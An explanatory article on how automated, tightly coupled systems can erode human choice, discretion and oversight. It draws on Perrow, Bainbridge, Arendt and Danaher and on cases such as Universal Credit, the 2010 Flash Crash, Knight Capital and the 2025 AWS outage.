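# The tyranny of automation: how automated, tightly coupled systems can reduce human freedom and oversight

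## What does "tyranny of automation" mean?

"Tyranny of automation" refers to the worry that people lose the power to choose, object or intervene when machines make the decisions and are so closely connected that nobody has the time, knowledge or authority to change the result. The worry extends to welfare offices, tax authorities, insurers, shops, aircraft and weapons. It predates the current wave of artificial intelligence, and several of the worst cases involve ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

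The phrase has no single author or settled definition. Similar language appears in an account of a 1972 meeting of AI researchers and others at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, led by Donald Michie, director of the University of Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence. *1972 warnten AI-Forscher vor politischer Tyrannei durch Automatisierung* (2026), published on the German site AInauten, summarises a letter in which his son Jonathan recalled the meeting. According to that summary, the group's early concerns included political tyranny, the erosion of human autonomy and social coercion driven by automation. The wording may be Jonathan's, from more than fifty years later, rather than the group's.

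Later writers mostly prefer the word "algorithm". The philosopher and psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag, in *The Tyranny of Algorithms*, warns about big data's growing role in deciding the course of people's lives, from mass surveillance to predictive policing. The law professor Daniel Solove, in a post on his site TeachPrivacy, applies the same expression to insurance denials, predictions about borrowers and job applicants, and social media feeds that bury posts containing links. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* asks whether couriers and drivers are subject to uncontrolled power when a company's software sets their tasks, pay and routes. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, frames the remedy as a right. The popular version is "computer says no", which Sutherland (2026), in *The 'airport effect' that's ruining modern life*, traces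 to an East German film segment of the 1970s. It became a British idiom only through the comedy series *Little Britain* in 2004.

These people do not all fear the same thing. Solove's label is loose enough to cover both a feed that makes a post hard to find and a program that stops pension payments, though the two work differently and have different stakes. Identifying who is harmed and what they lose helps make the concern precise.

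### Choice, discretion and oversight

Automation most immediately limits the people its decisions affect, who can no longer choose, refuse or explain. Pelican Crossing (2018), a technology blog, describes airport shops that ask customers to scan a boarding card so that the shop can reclaim sales tax. Customers have no legal duty to comply, and they can refuse a human cashier by saying no. The self-checkout has no way to accept a refusal, so the sale stalls until an employee enters an override code, which lets a person replace the system's result with another. Customers have the same legal right to refuse at the self-checkout, but using it depends on whether an employee with the code is nearby and how many other machines that employee has to mind.

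Officials may lose discretion, the authority to judge a case on its facts and depart from the standard result. Above the Law's *Skynet But For Welfare* (2019) reports complaints from people claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Several said that civil servants already seemed to follow the computer's decisions and could not overrule them. These accounts don't show whether the officials had no power to override the system or were afraid to use it, because claimants get the same answer in both cases.

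Managers, courts and the public can lose oversight, meaning the ability to see how a system works and to change it. Solove's example is nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after an illness or injury. Under a Medicare Advantage plan, which is private cover within the US public scheme for older people, a patient who spends three days in hospital is typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home. According to an investigation by the news outlet Stat and a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare, patients rarely stayed more than 14 days before receiving payment denials. The lawsuit alleges a 90% error rate. Patients and doctors who asked how the algorithm worked were told only that it was proprietary, so they could not check its estimates.

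For government agencies, the loss of oversight raises a constitutional problem. In *The Automated Administrative State*, the law professors Calo and Citron (2021) point out that expertise and nimbleness justify giving agencies power in the first place. An agency whose staff can neither explain nor adjust its system has given up both. Calo and Citron would still have agencies use technology, but only when it strengthens the qualities that make them legitimate.

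Each of these losses can occur without the others. A tribunal may have full power to reverse a decision that the caseworker could not change, and a caseworker may be able to override the software without knowing why it flagged the claim. In practice, the losses tend to make one another worse. The customer's choice depended on the cashier's discretion to take effect, and an agency that takes discretion away from its front-line staff silences the people most likely to notice when a rule is producing bad results.

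Clerks with rule books did much of this long before computers. Sutherland himself likens "computer says no" to the older British insult "jobsworth", for an official who hides behind petty rules, and links it to defensive decision-making, in which people choose what protects them over what is likely to turn out well. But a clerk under a strict rule can still break it and take the consequences, bend it quietly, or take the case to a superior. A payment screen that accepts only the calculated figure prevents all three, however sympathetic the person using it.

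### Automation and the human in the loop

Engineers have defined automation in several ways. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, on automation in aviation, quotes a 1956 definition, "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". It also quotes a 1991 definition, later widely accepted, of automation as a process that controls a task without human intervention. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines it as a device or system independently doing what a human formerly did. A textbook chapter on human-computer interaction, also called *Automation*, quotes a broader definition that includes devices that do only part of a job, and jobs that no human ever did but conceivably could.

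The broader definition suits public administration, where software often handles one part of a case and staff handle the rest. Automated decision-making therefore means using software to make a decision about a person, or to carry out a step that settles the result. A program that calculates a claimant's income qualifies if that figure determines the entitlement and nobody checks it afterwards, but a program that prints the letter after an officer has decided does not.

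People can take part in automated systems to different degrees, and the usual labels for these degrees come from the debate over military drones. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and intervene. With humans out of the loop, people have no part in the action. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) applied these labels to tax enforcement in *The Threat of Algocracy*, and an audit illustrates how they differ.

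Suppose a tax authority has software that compares every return with bank records and ranks the suspicious ones. If an inspector must approve each audit notice before it goes out, she is in the loop. If the notices go out automatically while she watches the list and can cancel any of them, she is on the loop. If the software picks the taxpayer, issues the assessment and takes the money from his wages with no inspector assigned, people are out of the loop. As a rough test, the inspector is in the loop if audits stop when she is away, and on it at best if they continue.

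Not all writers define these labels the same way. In Danaher's version of on-the-loop, the system automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants and even court summonses, but humans still choose whether to carry them out, which by the lunch test puts them in the loop for that last step. The labels also describe a person's formal position but not how much she can do with it. Danaher observes that people may become "mere implementers" of the machine's judgment. He adds that some systems rely on factors too complex for humans to understand, so even a person in the loop may be poorly equipped to second-guess the result.

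### Tight coupling, slack and interactive complexity

An inspector with full formal authority can still arrive too late. The sociologist Charles Perrow provided the vocabulary for this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999), a study of nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical works and other hazardous technologies. He classified these systems by how closely their parts are linked and how predictably those parts affect one another.

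Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is so little slack between them that a change in one reaches the other before anyone can step in. Slack is the spare time, stock, staff or alternatives that let a system absorb an error. The book describes tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in a passage quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that in a tightly coupled system the processing cannot wait, the steps come in one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and any reserves have to be designed in. In a loosely coupled system, steps can wait or change places, and people can often improvise substitutes. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for health professionals, stresses that a tightly coupled process, once in motion, must finish within a certain period. By that standard,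 it counts hospitals as tightly coupled but not other health care organisations.

A welfare payment can be tightly or loosely coupled to the records behind it. Suppose a clerk mistypes a code, and a woman's record now shows that she has moved abroad. In one office, the payment program reads the record overnight and drops her from Friday's run. She finds out when her rent payment bounces, and by then the office has to restore a payment that has already failed. In another office, the same change triggers a letter, and the money continues for a month. She telephones, and somebody checks her file and corrects the error. Both offices apply the same rule, that people who live abroad do not qualify, but the second allows time to correct a mistake before the money stops. That delay also means it pays an extra month to everyone who really has left the country. Perrow acknowledges this trade-off in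 general terms, noting that designers may need tight coupling to get the most economical operation and the highest speed.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. If the woman's record changed because the council had renumbered her street, and the benefits program treated an unrecognised address as a foreign one, no clerk made a mistake. Each procedure was sensible on its own, but nobody had considered how the two would interact. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a military example. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and a software fault disabled their navigation, their fuel subsystems and some of their communications, though few people would expect a fuel system to depend on the date.

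Perrow treated the two properties as independent and plotted familiar organisations on a chart with one property on each axis.

| | Linear (predictable) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University, welfare agency |

A dam is easy to understand, but it can't be paused, and when one part fails, others follow. A university is unpredictable, but it can replace an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow goes beyond these definitions in his best-known claim, that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however hard people try to avoid them.

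Perrow classed the welfare agency as loosely coupled in 1984, when a decision could still wait in someone's tray. Horowitz and colleagues describe slack as time, visibility and opportunity for human intervention, and they note that automation can both tighten the coupling between components and speed up their actions. An agency that connects its records directly to its payments therefore moves up the table, towards the power plant. This is an inference from Perrow's scheme, not his own claim, but it explains why ideas from reactor safety apply to a welfare agency.

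*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), a paper from MIT, goes further and argues that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. Perrow's example of the dam counts against this as a general law. The claim is more plausible for linked databases, since each new connection lets one office's clerical habits affect another's decisions.

### Why simple software is enough

A machine doesn't have to learn to meet these definitions. Horowitz and colleagues describe an older kind of system, in which experts write if-then rules and the computer applies them. Airliners and nuclear plants have relied on such systems for decades. These systems work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have.

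A rule of that kind can cause every loss described above. Suppose a program stops a payment whenever recorded income exceeds the limit. A claimant whose employer paid two months' wages on one day has no box in which to explain this, and a caseworker who can see what happened cannot restore the money. The manager sees a total of stopped payments, which doesn't show whether the stops were right, and changing the rule means commissioning new software. Any competent programmer could read that line of code in seconds, but few people outside the technical team ever see it. Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* makes the same point about algorithms in general, noting that engineers are often the only people who can understand the code or even see it.

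Universal Credit shows how much harm a simple rule can do. Columbia Journalism Review's *When automation in government services fails* describes Universal Credit's automated assessment period, which leaves new claimants without benefits for five weeks. Human Rights Watch (2020) blamed the scheme's algorithm for terrible hardship, while noting that it was "simply doing what it was programmed to do". The fault lay in the policy, which the software applied to everyone, so debugging would not have helped.

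There are two reasons to expect the problem to grow with advanced AI, though it also exists without AI. First, a learned model's reasons may be impossible to put into words, even for someone with full access to the model, whereas the income rule is obscure only to people without access to it. Second, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the more capable an automated system becomes, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably.

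### Job loss and machine takeover

Much public argument about automation concerns employment. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026), for example, asks how far AI is about automating human labour and argues for tools that help workers instead. Loss of control is a separate issue, because a benefits office can keep all its staff but let them do no more than read out what is on the screen, or replace its filing clerks with software without taking any choice away from anyone. Automation might even increase discretion. The official defence of automating Universal Credit, quoted in Above the Law, was that it freed staff to support the people who needed them most. Staff time is a form of slack, so this argument is sound provided that the staff who gain time also have the authority to change a result.

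The concern also doesn't depend on machines pursuing aims of their own. Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for governance through algorithms that structure and constrain how people take part. He expressly excludes the scenario in which artificial agents seize control of government and run it in their own interests. He allows that something like this may be possible one day, but his subject is more mundane and already exists. Human Rights Watch advises people to fear those who run the machines rather than the machines themselves. In the self-checkout example, somebody at the company decided that a customer should need a code to refuse the request for a boarding card.

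## Why do operators lose control of tightly coupled systems?

Perrow argued that some systems leave their operators too little time to act and too little understanding of what is happening. An employee with the override code can fix a stalled self-checkout because the sale can be paused, but a chemical reaction or a fall in a share price continues while operators decide what to do. Automation adds to the difficulty because people who rarely control a process get worse at it.

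### Perrow's argument

Something is usually going wrong in any large system. Perrow traces failures to design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. Engineers expect such failures and provide backups, so a single one rarely does much harm. Perrow focuses on accidents in which several small failures interact in a way nobody planned for.

One of his examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place, and it lay closer to the surface than they indicated. The scrape happened to open a gash beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. When trained firefighters later opened a door, the heat burst three small gas tanks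 stored behind it. The series of explosions convinced them that the oil was still producing explosive gas, and they gave up on that part of the ship.

Storing empty tanks there was sensible, and so was the firefighters' retreat. Perrow argues that, for some critical period, people in the middle of such an accident can't tell what is happening. Often they can't see the interactions, and when they can, they may not believe them. They act on a picture of the system that was accurate until recently, and an investigator can say what they should have done only afterwards.

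Operators lose control of tightly coupled systems because a disturbance keeps spreading while they work out what it is, and a wrong guess may make it worse. They depend on whatever safety devices the designers thought to include.

Perrow thinks adding more safety devices often backfires. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that redundant components (spares that take over when the main part fails) were both the main defence against failure and a main source of it. Each spare is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

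Perrow calls the accidents of complex, tightly coupled systems "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In an essay written after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, he said that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everybody tries very hard to be safe.

He also argued that no way of organising the staff fully solves the problem. Tight coupling calls for central command, because when there is one correct sequence and no time to discuss it, everyone has to carry out the prescribed step at once, and a local experiment could wreck the whole process. But if the system is also complex, the prescribed steps don't cover unforeseen interactions, and the people nearest to them need to use their own judgement because they have the best chance of understanding them. Operators of such a system therefore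 have to obey instantly and think for themselves. The software engineer's essay *Can software learn from nuclear power?* applies this dilemma to cloud computing and observes that central control often prevails, so complex failures can go unnoticed or misdiagnosed for hours.

### How much time is enough?

Operators can lose control of a tightly coupled system when an error spreads faster than they can respond. Suppose an error passes through ten automated stages, each taking two seconds, and does its damage at the end of the tenth. If an operator needs 300 seconds to notice the error, diagnose it and act, she can prevent the damage only if the designers add at least 280 seconds of slack. In general, for *n* stages of *t* seconds each and an operator who needs *R* seconds, the added slack *S* must satisfy *S* ≥ *R* − *nt*.

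Modest improvements don't close a gap this large. Running every stage at half speed gains 20 seconds, and training the operator to respond in four minutes gains another 60, but she is still 200 seconds late. The designers have to build in a hold, either in one place or spread over the stages, or have a machine stop the process.

The hold must last at least 280 seconds, even if the operator's five minutes begin when the error does. If the first visible sign appears halfway through, after ten seconds, the hold must last 290 seconds. A single hold before the last stage also protects only that stage. If the fourth stage has already sent letters or placed orders, somebody has to undo them.

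The five minutes are the least certain figure in the calculation. Complex systems produce unfamiliar interactions, which take longer to diagnose than familiar faults, and tight coupling leaves the operator less time to diagnose them. Her response also depends on how well she knows the process, and automation does some of its harm by weakening that knowledge.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what is left for people to do in an automated industrial plant. She noted that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so the cases they handle are rare and difficult.

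Taking over manual control requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who wants to move a process to a new level makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the target. An inexperienced one overshoots, then corrects too far, and the output keeps swinging above and below the target. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. She will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading means the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own adjustment. Yet she needs more skill than usual, because she takes over when something is wrong.

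Operators' knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Four decades later, most of those former manual operators have retired.

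An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. By comparison, the five minutes in the example above seem generous to the operator.

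Bainbridge considered it close to impossible for operators to monitor an automated system. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

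Operators can't verify each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company also chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what standard operators should use. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an impossible task, and her argument applies even to operators with no bias towards trusting machines.

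Her paper is short and relies mostly on earlier studies and experience in process plants. It doesn't measure how much control operators lose, and she acknowledged that manual operators also miss changes in readings they don't need for their work. She proposed shutting the process down automatically where that is cheap, letting operators control it by hand for part of each shift, and training them on simulators. For failures that develop within seconds, she saw no useful role for the operator. She argued that designers must provide a reliable automatic response to these failures, and that if they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

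Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Unusually precise records from financial markets show how fast a tightly coupled system can fail. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US markets in shares and futures, investigated jointly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their staffs' findings, with times given in US Eastern time.

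At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

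The algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly with one another. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holdings. The price fell 1.7% in roughly the same period.

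At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and withdraw orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the original algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Each program seems to have worked much as its owner intended. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analysed transaction records from that day and the three before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. It also found that the market had little slack. The combined net holdings of the firms that normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

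The crisis in individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000, was less simple. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation, which provided the kind of slack that the arithmetic shows is needed. Staff had to consider whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms traded by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their usual securities. Many others withdrew from the market. The pauses gave each firm time to think, but together they removed the buyers on whom everyone else relied.

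People had their clearest opportunity to act when the fund chose how to sell, before 2:32. Their next effective opportunity came after the market closed, when the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price got no relief. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which had dropped nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points down.

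### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had much more time to react and still lost more than $460 million. The official account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, staff moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, but didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders to the market because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight's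 system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails referring to the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. When trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from.

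Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no clear rule on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old code started running on those servers too.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, nine times as long as the operator in the arithmetic example needed, but they didn't understand the fault and didn't decide to disconnect first and diagnose later. The example assumed that all the damage comes at the end, whereas Knight's losses grew as the orders went out. If those losses were spread evenly over the 45 minutes, they came to more than $10 million a minute, and Knight would have lost around $50 million even with a five-minute response.

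The accident fits Perrow's description of how failures interact, but it was probably not a normal accident by his definition, because Knight had not done everything it could to prevent it. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. It also found that Knight had responded narrowly to earlier errors, including one in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million.

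### The AWS outage, 19–20 October 2025

The third failure comes closer to Perrow's model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations, had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), gives times in US Pacific time.

It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find the database through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of network addresses. AWS updates its directory entries automatically. One program, the Planner, writes plans listing the addresses to use, and another, the Enactor, applies them. Three independent copies of the Enactor run in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

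That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the region's main entry, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its own older one. The second Enactor then ran its routine clean-up of outdated plans and deleted the one now in use, which left the entry empty at 11:48 p.m. The deletion also put the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from installing a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

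AWS engineers started work immediately and identified the cause after 50 minutes, at 12:38 a.m. They restored the directory entries by 2:25. In between, they also repaired internal tools they needed for the recovery, which the same failure had disabled. Customers couldn't open a support case until 2:40, because another system was wrongly blocking legitimate users.

Restoring the database set off the next failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it now tried to reconnect to them all. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 the system had recovered. That left a backlog of network updates, so new servers went into use before their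 connections were ready. Automatic health checks then failed on working equipment and took it out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

Outside organisations had even less control. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS gave no figure for the financial losses. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could correct the fault.

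The outage supports Perrow's warning about redundancy, since the fault required two Enactors working at once, and AWS ran several to make the system more reliable. It also illustrates Bainbridge's point about rare, hard cases, because the automation handled routine updates without help and left people to deal with a situation for which nobody had written instructions. The engineers did regain control. They had enough slack to recover because many virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, and they could slow the flow of new work while they made repairs.

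### Are such accidents inevitable?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others reached a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work but have good safety records. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included two US aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, summarises the research as finding that these organisations have deep technical expertise, give safety a high priority, pay attention to small problems and learn from them. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that they have several independent channels for communication and decisions, train continuously, and give the people closest to a danger the authority to respond to it.

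Weick also suggested that a strong shared culture of reliability can resolve Perrow's dilemma by letting an organisation be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Front-line workers can depart from a foolish rule in a crisis because they share their superiors' priorities and know the technology in detail.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the organisations in these studies didn't have the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is their main example. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and flights into phases, with tight control over the handover of aircraft between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Different kinds of flight use different parts of the airspace. They argue that the system is safe because its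 designers deliberately loosened the coupling.

Carriers have slack too, at least in peacetime, when the researchers observed them. Crews can delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flying in bad weather. The carriers' technology was also stable and well understood. La Porte himself, writing with Paula Consolini, described people in such organisations as knowing "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity.

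This reply seems right about air traffic control. Perrow had already written that better organisation and technical fixes appeared to have reduced its complexity and coupling. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a good culture can make a tightly coupled system safe, and it limits what a bank or a software company can learn from these organisations. Dulac and colleagues point out that safety was the main purpose of most of the organisations studied, whereas most companies have to trade it off against other goals. Knight, for example, was installing new software so that its customers could join a trading programme that started on 1 August.

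The same critics think Perrow was too pessimistic. In their reading, he could argue that every attempt to make these systems safer adds complexity only because he considered just one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a safe one, remove unnecessary functions, fit interlocks that prevent dangerous combinations of actions, or separate parts that don't need to affect one another. Several of these measures make a system simpler. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident to limit the harm. For example, they can put lifeboats on a ship without listing all the ways it might sink.

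This criticism goes a little too far as a description of Perrow, given what he wrote about air traffic control. In his essay after Fukushima, he proposed abandoning only systems such as existing nuclear plants, which he believed nobody could divide into smaller independent units. But the criticism does weaken any general claim that accidents are inevitable, because that conclusion doesn't follow if designers can loosen the coupling.

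The historical record also does not fit Perrow's chart well. Leveson and colleagues note that he classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which he placed much lower on the chart, has long been dangerous. Perrow could answer that "normal" never meant frequent, and that chart position describes how accidents happen rather than how many people they kill. But that answer makes the theory very hard to test, since a long run of safe years would never count against it.

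Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, and then looked for evidence to support that judgment. Leveson and colleagues propose classifying each system by its design instead of its industry. Two nuclear plants can have different degrees of coupling and, by the same reasoning, so can two benefits offices.

When parts interact unpredictably and errors spread faster than people can diagnose them, operators will sometimes lose control, however skilled they are. Some of that speed is physical, as in a nuclear reaction. In administrative and commercial software, much of it comes from decisions about cost and convenience. AWS, for example, used a single DNS plan for a whole region because that made capacity much easier to manage.

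## Can automation reduce freedom even when it decides correctly?

Better engineering might have kept Knight Capital and AWS from losing control, but some philosophers and lawyers object to automated decisions even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a program calculates everyone's housing benefit correctly and pays it on time. Claimants may still have grounds for complaint. Hannah Arendt was concerned with who answers for a decision. John Danaher asks whether citizens can understand it and take part in making it, and Philip Pettit asks whether they can contest it. Lawrence Lessig and Roger Brownsword ask whether people can still disobey.

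### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt was thinking of offices full of people, not computers. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy as an intricate system of bureaux in which nobody, "neither the few nor the many", bears responsibility. She called it "the rule by Nobody". Her reasoning is short:

1. A government that does not have to give an account of itself is a tyranny.
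2. In a bureaucracy, nobody is responsible for what the system does.
3. Bureaucracy is therefore a tyranny, and the worst kind, because its subjects have no one even to ask.

Hannah Arendt wrote in The New York Review of Books that people under a fully developed bureaucracy have nobody to argue with, bring grievances to or put pressure on, and she called this "a tyranny without a tyrant". None of this depends on the bureaucracy making mistakes.

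Arendt had earlier worried about almost the opposite problem. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), *The Origins of Totalitarianism* treated bureaucracy as the way European powers ruled India, Egypt and Algeria, outside the law and through the personal power of officials. Software that applies the same rule to everyone would remedy that kind of government. But it worsens the problem she worried about later, because the caseworker can only read out a figure and has no decision of her own to defend, the programmer followed a specification, and the minister approved a policy years ago.

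Even when a system makes the decision, somebody chose the rule it applies. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), who on the whole defend automated government in *Rule by Automation*, accept that people can blame a system's designer just as they can blame a bureaucrat's boss. But the further the designer is from the decision, the easier it is to claim that nobody could have foreseen the result, and sometimes the claim is true. Sparks and Jayaram think that automation also removes something valuable. A citizen can judge the official who judges them, and the official may feel their blame or resentment. That gives the citizen a little influence over how the official applies the law. People can criticise a program, but resenting it doesn't affect how it applies the law.

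Arendt's second premise describes how governments tend to organise themselves, but they could do it differently. A legislature could require a named official to defend each system's results in public and give that official the power to change them. Arendt's argument would then no longer apply to that system, though the official would still be far removed from each citizen's case.

Arendt also thought that rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which might let "one man with a pushbutton" destroy whomever he pleased. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) applies a similar thought to civilian government. The founders of the United States divided power on the assumption that human institutions would resist its concentration.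 Much of that resistance came from officials with different views and incentives, and automated agencies provide less of it.

Automating the housing program can reduce freedom even if the system decides correctly today. If next year's government orders the program to stop paying the government's critics, the staff who might have refused will no longer be there. Such resistance isn't always admirable, since a prejudiced clerk can just as easily obstruct a just law.

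### Danaher on participation and understanding

Danaher's argument concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to impose its decisions on people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticizes much of the writing on automated decisions for using the word without engaging with the philosophy behind it. Danaher does engage with it. He thinks a procedure's legitimacy depends on both its results and how it treats the people involved, while some philosophers consider only one of these. Judging by results alone would let a court mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts, and if only treatment counted, a respectful procedure could be legitimate however bad its decisions were.

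Danaher builds on an argument that the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist it. It concerns epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and a procedure's legitimacy depends on reaching the better ones.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
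4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

Estlund rejects the conclusion because a government has to justify its procedures with reasons that the people subject to them can understand, and experts often can't supply such reasons. They may be unable to put all they know into words, or to explain it to anyone else.

Danaher noticed that the favoured decision-maker in this argument need not be a person. Governments may choose software because it is faster and more accurate, which is the same reason for preferring experts, and they run into the same objection. His own argument has three steps:

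1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

His example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone could learn the layout. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side. Less stock goes to waste, and the workers know roughly why the system exists, but they can't find anything without it.

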